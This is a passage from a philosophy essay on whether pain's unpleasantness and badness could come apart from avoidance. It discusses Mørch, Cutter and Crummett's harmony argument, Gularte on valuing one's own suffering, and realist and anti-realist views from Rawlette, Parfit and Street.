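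If this is right, it also undermines Mørch's thought experiment about Maya, who feels pain for the first time when she steps on a nail. Readers may be recoiling from the thought of a nail through the foot. Even if they imagine the pain alone, they have associated pain with injury all their lives, and they still do when told that Maya never has. The proposal also fits people who bite the inside of a cheek because they like the slight pain, and stop liking it around the point where it might do damage.

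Mørch could reply that a mild pain someone likes isn't unpleasant, so it was never supposed to repel them. The learning proposal would require the learning to begin very early, since newborn babies already cry in pain. It also has to explain why interpreting a sensation as bad feels awful, and why this awful feeling leads to avoidance. If the feeling could have led to pursuit instead, the original question remains unanswered.

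Another objection to Mørch is that no single response follows from every pain. Someone with a headache may take a pill, drink water or lie down, and someone with a scalded hand may turn off the tap. These responses involve different processes in the brain. Mørch can reply that they are all attempts to get rid of the pain, but then the feeling has to compel a general aim, and the person's beliefs have to determine how they pursue it. Whether an engineer could attach the feeling to a different aim again depends on whether the feeling's power is essential to it.

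### Cutter and Crummett's argument for a designer

Cutter and Crummett, in *Psychophysical Harmony*, use the same puzzle to argue for the existence of God. "Psychophysical harmony" is their name for the fortunate way conscious states fit with physical states and with one another. They start by assuming dualism, the view that feelings and physical facts are distinct and connected only by laws of nature that could have been different. They also assume that physical causes are enough to explain everything the brain and body do.

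On these assumptions, damage to the body puts the brain into a state that causes avoidance. Evolution explains why brains have such a state, but not why the laws pair it with pain. If the laws had paired it with pleasure, and paired the state that causes pursuit with pain, we would behave just as we do now. Cutter and Crummett call life in that world "a pathetic farce", in which we would cower from pleasure and happily inflict pain on the people we love.

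Cutter and Crummett describe a second kind of harmony between feelings and what people say about them. A machine could make sounds and print words, always printing "LOUD" just before a loud noise and "HIGH" just before a high one. A shared cause inside the machine would explain why the words and sounds go together, but not why the words are *true* of the sounds. People who say "this experience is bad" when they are in pain are like that machine. If pain and pleasure were swapped, they would say it about pleasure, and Cutter and Crummett think it would plausibly be false.

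The argument for God compares how likely harmony is with and without a designer who cares about value. It uses a standard rule of probability:

*odds of theism after the evidence = odds before × (probability of harmony if theism is true ÷ probability of harmony if atheism is true)*

In Cutter and Crummett's example, theism starts out one tenth as probable as atheism, and harmony is 50 times more likely if theism is true than if atheism is. The new odds of theism to atheism are 1/10 × 50 = 5, so a person who gave theism a probability of about 9 per cent should now give it about 83 per cent. They consider 50 a very conservative figure.

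For pain and pleasure alone, it may be too high. If the chance of harmony without a designer is one in three, harmony is only three times more likely with a designer certain to choose it, which raises a 9 per cent probability of a designer to about 23 per cent. Cutter and Crummett can answer that harmony covers much more than pain. Someone who reaches for a ball, for instance, sees something round, not a triangle or random static. They also think that the simplest laws would give every physical state the same experience, such as a buzzing noise. Their conclusion therefore depends on the whole range of harmonies and on a hard-to-check judgement about which laws were likely.

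They quote Pautz, who asks why we shouldn't infer a cheese-loving God from all the cheese, or a suffering-loving God from all the suffering. They reply that a perfectly good God is a simpler and less arbitrary hypothesis than a cheese-loving one. *A Comprehensive Critique of the Argument from Psychophysical Harmony* (2023) objects that the world is much less harmonious than they suppose. A possible example of disharmony is the cocaine users who kept pressing a button for doses they called worthless, because they pursued the doses without enjoying them.

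### Rival explanations of harmony

Cutter and Crummett deny that functionalism predicts harmony. They accept that if pain is the state that causes avoidance, this identity would explain why the two occur together. But functionalism in general says only that pain is *some* functional state, and before looking, we couldn't have ruled out one that causes pursuit.

This reply works against functionalists who regard the identity as a discovery, like the discovery that water is H₂O. It doesn't work against those who think that "pain" means a state that causes avoidance, whom Cutter and Crummett set aside. For these functionalists, "pain might have attracted" was never a coherent possibility, so there is no luck to explain.

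One could also avoid the puzzle by saying that pain is bad only because people dislike or avoid it, so its badness automatically matches their behaviour. Cutter and Crummett respond by imagining a mind without a body that has exactly the same experience as someone under torture. It has no behaviour, yet its experience seems just as bad. If the badness instead comes from a *felt* dislike within the experience, they ask why that feeling goes with avoidance.

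Some physicists explain why our universe permits life by proposing a vast number of universes, most of them lifeless, and noting that we could only find ourselves in one that permits life. Mørch argues, as do Cutter and Crummett, that the same reasoning can't explain why we avoid pain, because creatures like Ian would also be alive and conscious, so we could have found ourselves among them.

Gómez-Torrente (2023), in *Consciousness, psychophysical harmony, and anthropic reasoning*, defends a version of the many-universes explanation. He supposes that all possible worlds exist, or at least a large variety of them. Only minds whose experiences seem to give them a fairly complete and accurate picture of the world can take science or philosophy seriously, so any mind that wonders about harmony will seem to itself to live in a harmonious world. This explains well why philosophers don't see random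 static, but it is less convincing for pleasure and pain, since someone who found eating agonising might still see the world accurately and write philosophy.

Saad (2022), in *Harmony in a panpsychist world*, suggests that most minds may not be harmonious. If consciousness exists throughout nature, including in particles or stars, most kinds of experience may have nothing to do with what their subjects do. Human harmony would then be like a winning lottery ticket, which is less surprising when many tickets were sold. People who think that only living things are conscious can't give this explanation without doubting whether other people's pains match their behaviour. Saad's proposal makes harmony less surprising only by positing an enormous number of minds for which there is no other evidence.

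Saad also requires that an explanation of harmony not rely on something equally puzzling or imply that harmony could easily have failed to occur. Most rival explanations don't meet this standard. For example, a law that experiences cause whatever behaviour they give most reason for would produce harmony, but the law itself would need explaining. He raises a similar problem for Mørch's view of phenomenal powers. Even if pain can't attract, there might be other possible feelings whose effects don't fit them, and the view doesn't explain why we have pains and pleasures instead of those.

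A person could also accept that harmony has no explanation. Mørch considers this bad practice when a good explanation is available. But it is reasonable for someone who finds panpsychism, God and necessary powers all harder to believe than a coincidence, especially if the probability of that coincidence is closer to one in three than to one in 59,049.

Schmid, in *The Problem of Psychonomic Harmony*, asks why the laws connecting matter and consciousness produce any experiences at all. A law could link a certain arrangement of matter to pain in a universe where that arrangement never occurs. Schmid argues that possible answers can borrow from the explanations of harmony, though several face new difficulties. This question comes before the one about Ian, because Ian's story assumes that the laws in his universe have something to apply to.

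### What an imagined reversal can establish

The explanations disagree about whether Ian could exist.

| Explanation of why pain repels | Could Ian exist? |
|---|---|
| "Pain" means a state that causes avoidance | No, the description is contradictory |
| Pain turned out to be a state that causes avoidance | No, though we can conceive of him |
| The feeling compels attempts at avoidance | No, except as someone whose attempts misfire |
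| A designer chose the laws | Yes, if the designer had chosen differently |
| All possible worlds exist | Yes, and he does exist if he is possible |
| Coincidence | Yes, under other laws |

Goff's story can't be used to decide between these answers, because he stipulates that Ian is attracted to his own pain, and a storyteller can stipulate something impossible. The story is useful for testing which views are compatible, and it shows that someone who rejects both functionalism and value realism needs another account of why Ian seems absurd.

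The probabilities in the harmony arguments don't establish that reversal is possible either. They measure what a person could reasonably have expected before learning how feelings and behaviour go together, and a person can reasonably expect something impossible. Ancient astronomers who thought the morning star and the evening star were two bodies could reasonably have expected one to outlast the other, which was impossible because both are Venus.

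Cutter and Crummett's argument would support the possibility of reversal if it succeeded, because a designer can choose to make pain repel creatures only if pain could have attracted them instead. But someone who doubts that the designer exists, or that it controls which feelings go with which brain states, has no reason from this argument to think that Ian could exist.

Ian lives under different laws of nature, so even if he is possible, that would show only that reversal is possible in the broadest sense. It would not settle whether an engineer in this universe could produce it by rewiring a brain.

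## Whether anyone can value their own suffering for its own sake

People who stop fighting their grief sometimes find it easier to bear. The philosopher Louis Gularte argued in 2023 that something similar must happen whenever people come to value their own suffering. Valuing brings a positive feeling, which makes the experience less awful, so they end up valuing a milder experience than the one they started with. If he is right, nobody can value their own suffering for its own sake. He bases his argument on what makes an experience the one it is and on what it takes to value something, so it doesn't depend on Mørch's claim that pain has a power to repel.

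### Why welcoming suffering would change it

Gularte uses "suffering experience" to mean everything a person is feeling at the time, including any neutral or pleasant parts. He prefers grief and sadness to physical pain as examples because some people seem to enjoy pain, and he thinks people who enjoy a pain don't really suffer from it, or suffer less. Each suffering experience has a degree of aversiveness, which is how bad it feels overall. That degree is essential to the experience, so an experience that felt less bad would be a different one.

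To value something, as he uses the word, a person must be disposed to feel positively about it and to be motivated in its favour in at least some circumstances. An opinion isn't enough. Suppose someone claims to be against racism but would never feel any hostility towards it or any urge to oppose it. This person may sincerely judge that racism is bad, but being against racism isn't one of their values.

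If someone values suffering only as a means, those circumstances needn't include the suffering itself. But to value a thing for its own sake is to value it for what it essentially is, and suffering is essentially a way of feeling. Gularte concludes that the test comes while the person is suffering and attending to what it is like. The rest of the argument is short:

1. A person values a suffering experience for its own sake only if they could feel positively about the whole of it while it was still fully aversive.
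2. Feeling positively about the experience would make it less aversive overall.
3. The person would then be having a different experience.
4. So nobody can value a suffering experience for its own sake.

He says the same about indifference, because he thinks a neutral feeling about the experience would dilute it too.

By this reasoning, hating the experience ought to make it worse, which would also turn it into a different experience. No one could then have any attitude to their own suffering. Gularte answers that suffering already includes an aversion to itself, at least when the person attends to it. Someone smarting from an insult hates both the insult and how it feels. That aversion can serve as the feeling that disvaluing requires, so a person can disvalue their suffering without adding anything to it.

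### The insult and the lollipop

Gularte tests his argument on a hypothetical person who is stung by an insult about their hairstyle while enjoying a lollipop. The aversive feeling outweighs the pleasant one by 3 to 1. Later the lollipop is gone, but the person has come to value the experience, and the pleasantness of valuing it has replaced that of the lollipop. The ratio is still 3 to 1, so the person now values a suffering experience that is exactly as aversive as the earlier one.

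The table adds two variations to his example. In one, the person starts to value the experience with the lollipop still in their mouth. In the other, the insult is also twice as hurtful.

| Experience | Aversive feeling | Pleasant feeling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult and lollipop | 3 | 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Insult, lollipop and valuing | 3 | 2 | 3 to 2 |
| Insult and valuing | 3 | 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Worse insult, lollipop and valuing | 6 | 2 | 3 to 1 |

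Gularte accepts that the experience in the third row is possible, and even that the person could value it for its degree of aversiveness. But he says it is a new experience, because the taste of the lollipop has gone and the person's liking for their own suffering has replaced it. He is asking which new attitudes a person can form towards an experience they are already having, and he still thinks the only possible one is disvaluing.

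That is a large concession to the reversal thesis. Gularte's argument rules out adding approval to an experience while keeping it the same experience, but it allows experiences that include approval from the start. An engineer could therefore rewire a woman to value every burn from its first instant. If her burns were somewhat worse than other people's apart from her approval, they could be just as aversive on balance with it included. She would then suffer as much as anyone else and value her suffering for its own sake.

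Suffering with nothing pleasant in it, which Gularte suggests is the clearest kind, may be an exception. If an experience has 3 units of aversive feeling and no pleasant feeling, no experience that includes approval can match it, because even at a ratio of 300 to 1 the mixture would contain something pleasant. This depends on measuring suffering by a ratio. If the measure is instead the aversive feeling *minus* the pleasant feeling, then 4 units of aversion with 1 of approval are exactly as bad as 3 units of aversion alone. Nothing in the example favours one measure over the other.

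The numbers also raise a problem for his claim about indifference. Adding a neutral feeling to a 3 to 1 mixture changes neither the ratio nor the difference. It would dilute the aversiveness only if the overall degree were something like an average. Adding one neutral part would then reduce the aversive share from three parts in four to three in five.

He could answer that indifference replaces the person's aversion to their own suffering. If that aversion is 1 of the 3 units, becoming indifferent would remove it and leave a ratio of 2 to 1. This is a better defence, but it depends heavily on the claim that suffering includes an aversion to itself, which is close to what the reversal thesis denies. The claim also isn't obvious, since a mouse may be terrified of a cat without having any attitude to its own terror.

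### How much depends on what counts as the same experience

The same reasoning would rule out valuing some experiences that aren't bad. If someone in a perfect calm, feeling neither good nor bad, felt positively about the calm, it would become slightly pleasant and so would no longer be the neutral experience they had set out to value. Nobody could then value a neutral calm for its own sake, though some people seem to. Gularte could reply that the calm people value is already mildly pleasant. Even so, the example suggests that the argument depends much less on the badness of suffering than on the assumption that any new feeling changes the experience.

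The requirement that people feel positively about an experience *while having it* is also open to doubt. A carpenter may love being so absorbed in her work that she forgets herself. If she paused to feel pleased about it, the absorption would end. She keeps her afternoons free for it and is glad of it afterwards, so it seems more natural to say that she values absorption for its own sake than to conclude, by Gularte's test, that she doesn't.

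If the carpenter counts, so might an agent who hates each burn while it lasts but longs for another once it is over. Heathwood's theory of unpleasantness left room for such an agent. Gularte would probably say that, between burns, the agent doesn't fully appreciate what it is longing for. That is a fair suspicion about someone who has never been burned, but it is much less convincing if the agent has been burned many times and remembers it well.

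His view does fit many ordinary cases. *Playing with Fire*, which discusses why people enjoy sad films and plays, reports the philosopher Berys Gaut's view that people can enjoy negative emotions in response to art, and that they never experience those emotions as truly negative. Kendall Walton similarly thinks that grief can be unpleasant but needn't be. Someone who weeps contentedly at a film certainly isn't suffering as a mourner does, but the viewer's grief may be milder because nobody has really died, not because the viewer enjoys it.

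In work in preparation, Gularte proposes that a negative feeling is suffering to the degree that it controls the person's attention. He discusses people in the acceptance stage of grief, people moved to despair by a work of art, and meditators who concentrate on their own suffering. By letting the suffering take up more of their attention, they can come to find it bearable, or even beautiful.

Such a mourner suffers at least as much as before by the attention measure, but less by the measure in the 2023 argument, because the whole experience is easier to tolerate. So whether she has welcomed her suffering or reduced it depends on which measure is right. Her case still falls short of the reversal thesis, which requires the experience to stay just as unpleasant.

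The same work defines a feeling as bad if and only if it is a felt motivation against whatever the person is attending to. If this is right, a person who attends to a burn and finds it unpleasant is already motivated against it, so an engineer couldn't reverse that motivation and keep the unpleasantness. This goes further than the 2023 argument, in which aversiveness is a familiar quality of experience, with no account of what it consists in. A philosopher who thinks unpleasantness is simply a way of feeling can accept the earlier argument but reject the definition.

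### Valuing only the unpleasant part

Gularte accepts that a person could value one unpleasant part of an experience for its own sake, such as the sting of an insult. His argument covers only the experience as a whole.

This may concede that someone can value their original experience. When the person with the lollipop begins to value what they are feeling, the ratio in their experience goes from 3:1 to 3:2. One could say that the original experience, including the sting and the lollipop, is still there as part of the new, larger one, so the person would be valuing exactly what they felt before. To resist this, Gularte has to say that the feelings blend, so that the original experience doesn't survive as a part. He does think that people always experience the good and bad parts of an experience together. But a listener also hears a violin and a cello together, and the violin part is still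 there when the cello comes in.

*The Garden and the Orchestra*, an article on well-being, describes the Evaluative Space Model of psychologists John Cacioppo and Gary Berntson, in which positive and negative valence are functionally independent and sometimes occur together as mixed feelings. On that model, a person could come to approve of their suffering without finding it less unpleasant. *The instantiation of values* instead suggests that enjoyment and suffering block each other, though it adds that nobody can tell in principle where enjoyment stops and something else, such as cruelty, takes over. Neither source reports an experiment that measured whether an unpleasant feeling stayed as unpleasant after people came to approve of it.

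Masochism again provides the most relevant human cases. Klein thinks that some masochistic sensations are both pleasant and painful. These sensations involve pushing against a boundary, and he calls them the "stubborn remainder" that other explanations of masochism can't account for. He adds that they are very rare, which would explain why Gularte's view seems right about most people. But painful sensations aren't always unpleasant, so even these may not combine pleasure with *unpleasantness*.

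Mitchell (2022), in *Liking that it hurts*, presents a masochist who likes that the pain hurts as a problem for desire theories of unpleasantness. If the masochist finds the pain unpleasant and has no wish for it to stop, those theories are wrong. Such a person would also be a problem for Gularte, who thinks all suffering includes an aversion to itself. Gularte could reply that someone who likes the hurt so thoroughly isn't suffering.

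Suppose an ordinary burn has 8 units of unpleasantness and nothing pleasant about it. A rewired woman feels the same 8 units but also has 2 units of approval directed at the unpleasantness itself. She is still suffering, since the experience is very bad on balance, and she values the unpleasant part for its own sake. Gularte's argument allows this. Her burn meets the condition of staying "just as unpleasant" if that phrase refers to the unpleasant part, which is unchanged, but not if it refers to the balance, which is slightly better. Such a small improvement seems a weak reason to deny that anyone could welcome suffering.

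### Judging suffering good without valuing it

Now suppose an engineer reverses only the link from unpleasantness to judgement. The woman hates the burn, snatches her hand away and sincerely says that what she felt was good. In Gularte's terms, she disvalues her suffering and judges it good. His argument doesn't rule her out, because it concerns valuing, and he allows that a person might sincerely judge something bad without any feeling against it, though he notes that some philosophers doubt this. His argument therefore doesn't count against the half of the reversal thesis that concerns judgement.

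The woman's judgement has to be more than a habit of saying "good". She might argue for it, conclude that anaesthetics are a mistake, and notice that her view conflicts with other people's. If she also felt ashamed of flinching, she would have a feeling that supported her judgement. By Gularte's test she still wouldn't value suffering for its own sake, since any warmth towards it would vanish or turn into a milder experience when she was burned. But she would be committed to her judgement in a way that the person in his example, who feels nothing about racism, isn't committed to opposing racism.

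Some philosophers already judge certain kinds of suffering good, though they presumably dislike it as much as anyone else. *Animal Morality* argues that if caring for others is intrinsically valuable, then so is the distress that sympathy involves. It quotes the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who suggests that an animal's grief for a dead child or parent may be part of "an attachment that is intrinsically good". In *Pain's Evils*, Swenson says that some pains are intrinsically good.

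The grieving animal is a less extreme case than the woman at the stove. Nussbaum values grief for its place in an attachment, and would have no reason to value the same unpleasantness if it came from a blocked sinus. The woman judges a burn good even when it isn't part of anything else. Her judgement is stranger, but it can still be sincere.

Her judgement that suffering is good may conflict with how the burn seems to her. *On the Intrinsic Badness of Suffering* claims that suffering comes with a sense that "this ought not be". If the engineer has changed only her judgement, she presumably still has that sense and overrules it. The essay concedes that its argument won't persuade anyone who says that suffering seems neutral to them. The woman couldn't truthfully say that, because her burns seem as bad to her as other people's burns seem to them.

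### Caligula and other people's suffering

Philosophers who doubt that anything is objectively bad sometimes imagine a perfectly informed sadist called Caligula, after the Roman emperor. He knows exactly how his victims feel, and the better he understands their suffering, the more he enjoys it. If he is making no mistake, it is hard to explain what it means for their suffering to be objectively bad. Gularte argues that this Caligula is impossible, because nobody who fully understood another person's suffering could value it or be indifferent to it.

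Gularte begins with what it takes to understand an experience. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson, a colour scientist called Mary has lived her whole life in grey surroundings and then sees a blue sky. Gularte imagines that she goes back to her grey room and forgets how blue looks. She now understands blueness less well than she did outside, but she understands it better again if a vivid memory of the sky comes to her. Gularte concludes that people fully understand an experience only while they are having it, remembering it vividly or simulating it.

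Gularte thinks that to understand that *someone else* is having an experience, a person has to use a simulation of that experience in a particular way. He imagines the biblical Job biting into a mealy, overripe apple while two friends think about it. Eliphaz vividly recalls the texture and adds, in words, that Job is experiencing something of that kind. Bildad recalls it just as vividly, but his simulation stands directly for Job's own mouthful, as when a reader absorbed in a biography seems to live through the events. Gularte thinks Eliphaz could have his thought with only a dim sense that Job is a real centre of experience, and that Bildad comes much closer to full understanding. He points out that memory works in a similar way, since a present image of last week's burrito represents a meal that is over.

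If the apple is replaced with grief, Caligula is in the same position as someone trying to value their own suffering. To understand Job's grief fully, he must simulate all of its aversiveness. If he then delights in it, his experience becomes less aversive, and he no longer represents how bad the grief is. Caligula might try to keep the simulation in one part of his mind and the delight in another. Gularte replies that if the two really are separate, only a part of Caligula understands the grief, and Caligula himself doesn't. Gularte adds that a person's suffering is objectively bad if everyone who fully understood it would be against it.

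The comparison with memory can be used against Gularte. A man may tell the story of a dreadful holiday with great amusement and still remember exactly how dreadful it was. His amusement makes his present state pleasant, but it doesn't make him think the holiday was pleasant. Caligula could similarly enjoy himself and still represent Job's grief accurately, unless an accurate representation has to feel as bad as the thing it represents. Gularte thinks full understanding does require this, but admits that this premise most needs further support.

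In *Compassionate Moral Realism*, the philosopher Colin Marshall argues that only compassionate people are fully in touch with others' pain. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes several objections that also apply here. One is that many philosophers think people can have concepts of experiences they aren't currently having. If so, Mary can still think about blue in her grey room, and Caligula can think about grief without feeling it.

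The review also cites several studies in which the emotions that led people to relieve suffering were often slightly pleasant. By Gularte's reasoning, a nurse who feels some warmth or hope as she comforts Job doesn't fully understand his grief either, because her experience is less aversive than his. Even a friend who simulated the grief perfectly wouldn't fully understand it if he were enjoying a lollipop at the time. The sadist would then share his lack of understanding with most kind people, so it is a poor explanation of what is wrong with him.

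Another of the review's objections uses Marshall's character Ruphurt. He sees a wombat with its leg in a steel trap and feels the same excruciating pain in his own leg, though he knows that his leg is fine. His pain resembles the wombat's more closely than ordinary compassion would, but it may make him want only relief for himself. Bildad could likewise respond to Job's grief by thinking about something else. Gularte has to answer that Bildad's simulation represents Job's grief, so being against what it represents means being against the grief itself. But a person can easily be against the simulation alone, which is why people look away from distressing photographs.

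Atiq (2025), in *Knowledge by acquaintance & impartial virtue*, defends a similar conclusion without relying on simulation. Atiq argues that if one person could be directly aware of another's very pain, and of the other's very aversion to it, the first person would feel averse to the pain too, because nothing in an aversion identifies whose it is. Atiq accepts that people may never be able to share a pain in this way, but thinks this inability can help explain why they care too little about one another.

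The closest real case may be Krista and Tatiana, conjoined twins with a bridge of neural tissue between their brains. After they fell while sledging, Krista said that she felt her sister's pain but that it didn't hurt her. This sounds as if she was aware of the pain but not averse to it. Atiq thinks it more likely that Krista felt a milder pain, or that the bridge didn't carry all of the unpleasantness, and notes that both twins eventually cried.

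Shared awareness would pass on whatever attitude the sufferer had. Atiq considers the worry that someone who shared everyone's experiences would also share a sadist's desire to hurt people, and replies that the needs of others would outweigh it. Similarly, if the woman at the stove had been rewired to feel drawn to her burns, a person who shared her experience would feel drawn to them too. Atiq defines suffering as including a felt aversion to pain, so without one she wouldn't count as suffering. The argument therefore depends on the premise that suffering repels the sufferer, and can't be used to show it.

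Even if Gularte is right about Caligula, a different kind of torturer is possible. An inquisitor might simulate his victim's agony perfectly, feel as strongly against it as the victim does, and still carry on because he judges that the agony is good. He would hate his work, but fully understanding the agony wouldn't necessarily stop him.

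## What a reversed agent would show about the badness of suffering

Suppose the reversal thesis is true and an engineer rewires a woman so that she seeks burns for their awfulness and sincerely judges them good in themselves. They still feel as awful to her as they do to anyone. She uses a heated plate that hurts as much as a stove but doesn't injure her skin. Either she is mistaken about her suffering or it isn't bad for her. Her neighbour, who has a cream that would numb her hand, would want to know which is true before deciding whether he has any reason to use it.

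### From what she wants to what is good for her

The woman's existence wouldn't settle whether the badness of suffering depends on how we are wired. An engineer could presumably rewire someone to feel certain that 7 + 5 is 13, and nobody would conclude that arithmetic depends on wiring. If the engineer made someone who hates coriander love it, nobody would say that this person was now wrong about coriander. The engineer has reversed a response in both cases, but only the response to the sum could be correct or incorrect. We would need to know whether the badness of suffering is more like a sum or more like a taste, and the rewiring provides no evidence about that.

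We can conclude from the woman's attitude that her burns aren't bad for her only if we add a premise, such as that nothing a person wholeheartedly values can be bad for them. To conclude that she is mistaken, we need the value realist's premise that suffering is bad whatever the sufferer's attitude, which Delon disputes in *Strangers to ourselves*. Philosophers were debating both premises long before anyone proposed this example.

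If a reversed agent were impossible, that wouldn't settle whether suffering is bad, either. Mørch may be right that pain compels everyone who feels it to try to avoid it, but something can compel avoidance without being bad. Moths, for example, would still be harmless even if every possible creature had a severe phobia that made it flee from them.

A reversed agent would undermine the popular argument that suffering must be bad because everyone who has felt it recoils from it. If such an agent is possible, the recoil depends partly on how brains are wired. A value realist can accept that, as Goff does when he calls a creature drawn to its own pain irrational but possible.

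The woman could also be wrong to call her burns good in themselves, and her neighbour wrong to call them bad in themselves. LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield (2023), in *The Axiology of Pain and Pleasure*, argue that pain is neither good nor bad in itself. They think pain accompanies bad things so regularly that people mistake the association for a property of the pain. Pain is good when it helps someone avoid harm or attend to an injury, and bad when it keeps them from doing what is good or right. On this view, the neighbour would have a reason to numb the woman's hand if, say, her afternoons at the plate left her children without dinner. The view is hard to accept in the case of a dying patient who spends a last hour in agony and could have done nothing else with the hour. Most people would say the agony made the hour bad.

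### Badness as a felt quality

Sharon Hewitt Rawlette holds that the woman's burns are bad because badness is part of how they feel. In *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, she imagines a scientist listing the qualities of conscious experience. After colours, sounds and smells, the scientist finds two more qualities that only the words "good" and "bad" describe accurately. She thinks people get their concepts of intrinsic goodness and badness from these two qualities, and that an unpleasant feeling is therefore intrinsically bad by definition.

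The philosopher G. E. Moore argued that definitions of this kind fail. People can sensibly ask whether pleasure is good, but not whether pleasure is pleasant, so "good" can't just mean "pleasant". Rawlette replies that the question seems open only because "good" can also mean "good in its effects" or "good overall", and some pleasures are neither. She thinks it would make no sense to say that unpleasant feelings are intrinsically good in every way. If someone earnestly said so, we would suspect they were talking about different feelings.

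That suspicion is hard to maintain about the rewired woman. She had ordinary burns for years before the engineer arrived, she remembers them, and she still uses "unpleasant" for the same feelings, so she seems to understand her own claim. If the claim makes sense, even though it is false, then being unpleasant and being intrinsically bad are different concepts, and Rawlette would need another argument that whatever is unpleasant is bad.

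Rawlette's doctoral dissertation, *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism* (Hewitt, 2008), suggests a better diagnosis. Rawlette notes that people easily mistake a goodness or badness they merely *associate* with pleasure for part of the pleasure itself. The woman may likewise associate goodness with her burns and mistake it for a quality of the burns. But Drescher attributes everyone's belief that pain is bad to a similar mistake, so Rawlette needs evidence that the ordinary belief is not just another association.

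Some of Rawlette's evidence comes from a dispute about how tranquillisers help with pain. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that if the painfulness of pain lay in the sensations alone, taking a tranquilliser or lying down couldn't help, because the sensations stay the same. Rawlette answers that the pill can reduce the feeling of badness while the stinging continues. She denies that this feeling is just avoidance or a plan to avoid something, because reflexes can pull a limb away without conscious pain, and newborn babies feel pain although they can't make plans.

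She also cites Paul Brand, who made gloves and socks with pressure sensors for people whose leprosy had left their hands and feet numb. The sensors warned the wearers when they were damaging a finger or toe, but the wearers carried on. Brand's team then tried a system that caused pain in a part of the body that still had feeling, and the patients switched it off. Rawlette infers that the brain needs to mark harm with something that people feel and that motivates them, and that it uses something intrinsically bad.

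The rewired woman would have loved Brand's second system and kept setting it off. If she is possible, Brand's patients were moved by their wiring as well as by the feeling. His failed gloves are then good evidence about what motivates human beings, but little evidence about value. Rawlette would have to rely on the scientist's inventory, in which the woman would write a different description.

If Rawlette is right about the inventory, the neighbour has a reason to use the cream. Rawlette reports that her own pain seems to warrant help from anyone who can give it. The woman's pain may not seem that way to her, but on Rawlette's theory its badness doesn't depend on her opinion. The neighbour must also count the woman's other feelings, because Rawlette thinks people should promote the greatest balance of good experience over bad. If the plate causes 8 units of unpleasantness and an afternoon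 without it would cause 10 units of miserable longing, he shouldn't use the cream. Any pleasure the woman takes in approving of the burn counts too. Rawlette counts even a torturer's pleasure as intrinsically good, although she thinks a disposition to enjoy torture is among the worst traits anyone could have.

### The man who doesn't care about Tuesdays

Derek Parfit agreed that suffering is bad whatever the sufferer wants, but he didn't identify its badness with a feeling. Delon explains that Parfit took it to be a basic truth that agony gives people reasons to want to avoid it, and thought these reasons didn't depend on anyone's attitudes.

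Parfit describes a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to whatever will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows how much the operation will hurt and has no strange beliefs about Tuesdays. Parfit thought the man's preference was plainly irrational, and that people who derive all reasons from desires would struggle to say why.

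*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses the philosopher Sharon Street's observation that if the man's preferences change when Tuesday begins, his earlier and later stages are in effect in conflict. He will bitterly regret the appointment. Someone who derives all reasons from desires can then criticise him too, because his plan defeats wishes he knows he is about to have. If he instead stays indifferent throughout Tuesday, he starts to resemble a patient with pain asymbolia, and it becomes doubtful that he is in agony at all.

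The rewired woman is a cleaner test of Parfit's claim than the man. She wants the burn before, during and after it, so she never regrets it, and she treats every day of the week the same. Regret and arbitrariness may be most of what makes the man seem irrational, and neither applies to her. If she still seems irrational, the most likely reason is that agony itself counts against what she does. Many people will find her irrational, but that isn't very strong evidence, because anyone who pictures her hand on the plate is likely to attribute to her a horror she doesn't feel.

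Her case also bears on Parfit's prediction that people would reach similar beliefs about value if they knew all the other relevant facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully and were free from distorting influences. The woman could know every fact about burns, reflect for years and still disagree with everyone else. Parfit could answer that the engineer was a distorting influence. He would then have to explain, without assuming that suffering is bad, why natural selection, which wired everyone else, was not one too.

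On Parfit's view, the woman has a strong reason to take her hand off the plate and fails to recognise it. Parfit also thought that everyone has reason to prevent or relieve suffering, no matter whose it is, so her neighbour has a reason to help. That doesn't automatically permit the neighbour to numb her hand against her will. A doctor has a reason to treat a patient's pain even if the patient refuses the drug, but the refusal may be a stronger reason not to.

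### Evolution and the evidence of introspection

Street doubts that people could have discovered the kind of badness Parfit believed in. Natural selection explains why humans hate cuts and burns, and it would have produced this hatred whether or not pain was bad independently of anyone's attitude. Delon sets out Street's resulting dilemma for realists. They can say that evolution pushed people towards the truth about value by chance, which would be an extraordinary coincidence. Or they can say that people evolved an ability to detect such truths, which poorly explains attitudes that were useful whether or not they were true.

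Street holds that pain is bad because people have negative attitudes towards it. She argues that there could be what she calls ideally coherent eccentrics, people whose values are bizarre but coherent and involve no factual error. On this view, if the rewired woman's values are coherent, her burns are good from her point of view, and there is no independent standard by which she could be wrong. But if she both craves the burn and desperately wants it to stop, her values conflict, and she would have to work out which she stands by.

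The neighbour's reasons would depend on his own values. If he cares most about people getting what they want, he should leave her alone, and if he hates suffering wherever it occurs, he has a reason to use the cream. Neither attitude would be a mistake. The case is more troubling if the woman thinks *everyone's* suffering is good and tries to use the plate on him. Street can say that he has every reason to stop her. But she can't say, as many people would want to, that the woman is wrong by a standard that applies to them both whatever they value.

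Delon attributes to the philosopher Skarsaune a reply that assumes pain really is bad. Evolution made people hate pain, so on that assumption it reliably led them to a true belief, and no coincidence is needed beyond the badness of pain itself. Delon points out that this gives no argument that pain is bad. The rewired woman could equally argue that if suffering is really good, the engineer reliably led her to a true belief. Her argument is as sound as Skarsaune's, so neither helps without separate evidence about the value of suffering.

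Street's argument doesn't support the woman's opinion either. The engineer who gave her the belief that suffering is good wasn't trying to give her true beliefs. Explaining where a belief came from can take away someone's justification for it but, as Delon says, can't show that it is false. At most, the argument would leave both the woman and her neighbour without good grounds for their beliefs about suffering.

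Neil Sinhababu thinks introspection supplies the separate evidence. He thinks people enjoying themselves can notice that pleasure is good in the same way that someone looking at a lemon can notice that the experience of yellow is bright. As Delon presents the argument, people's general ability to form beliefs about their experiences is reliable, and the belief that pleasure is good is a by-product of this ability, so evolution didn't have to select for the belief itself. People can then reason from the goodness of their own present pleasure to the goodness of everyone's, and the same goes for the badness of pain. Sinhababu also thinks moral disagreement is so widespread that most ways of forming moral beliefs must be unreliable, which makes introspection especially valuable.

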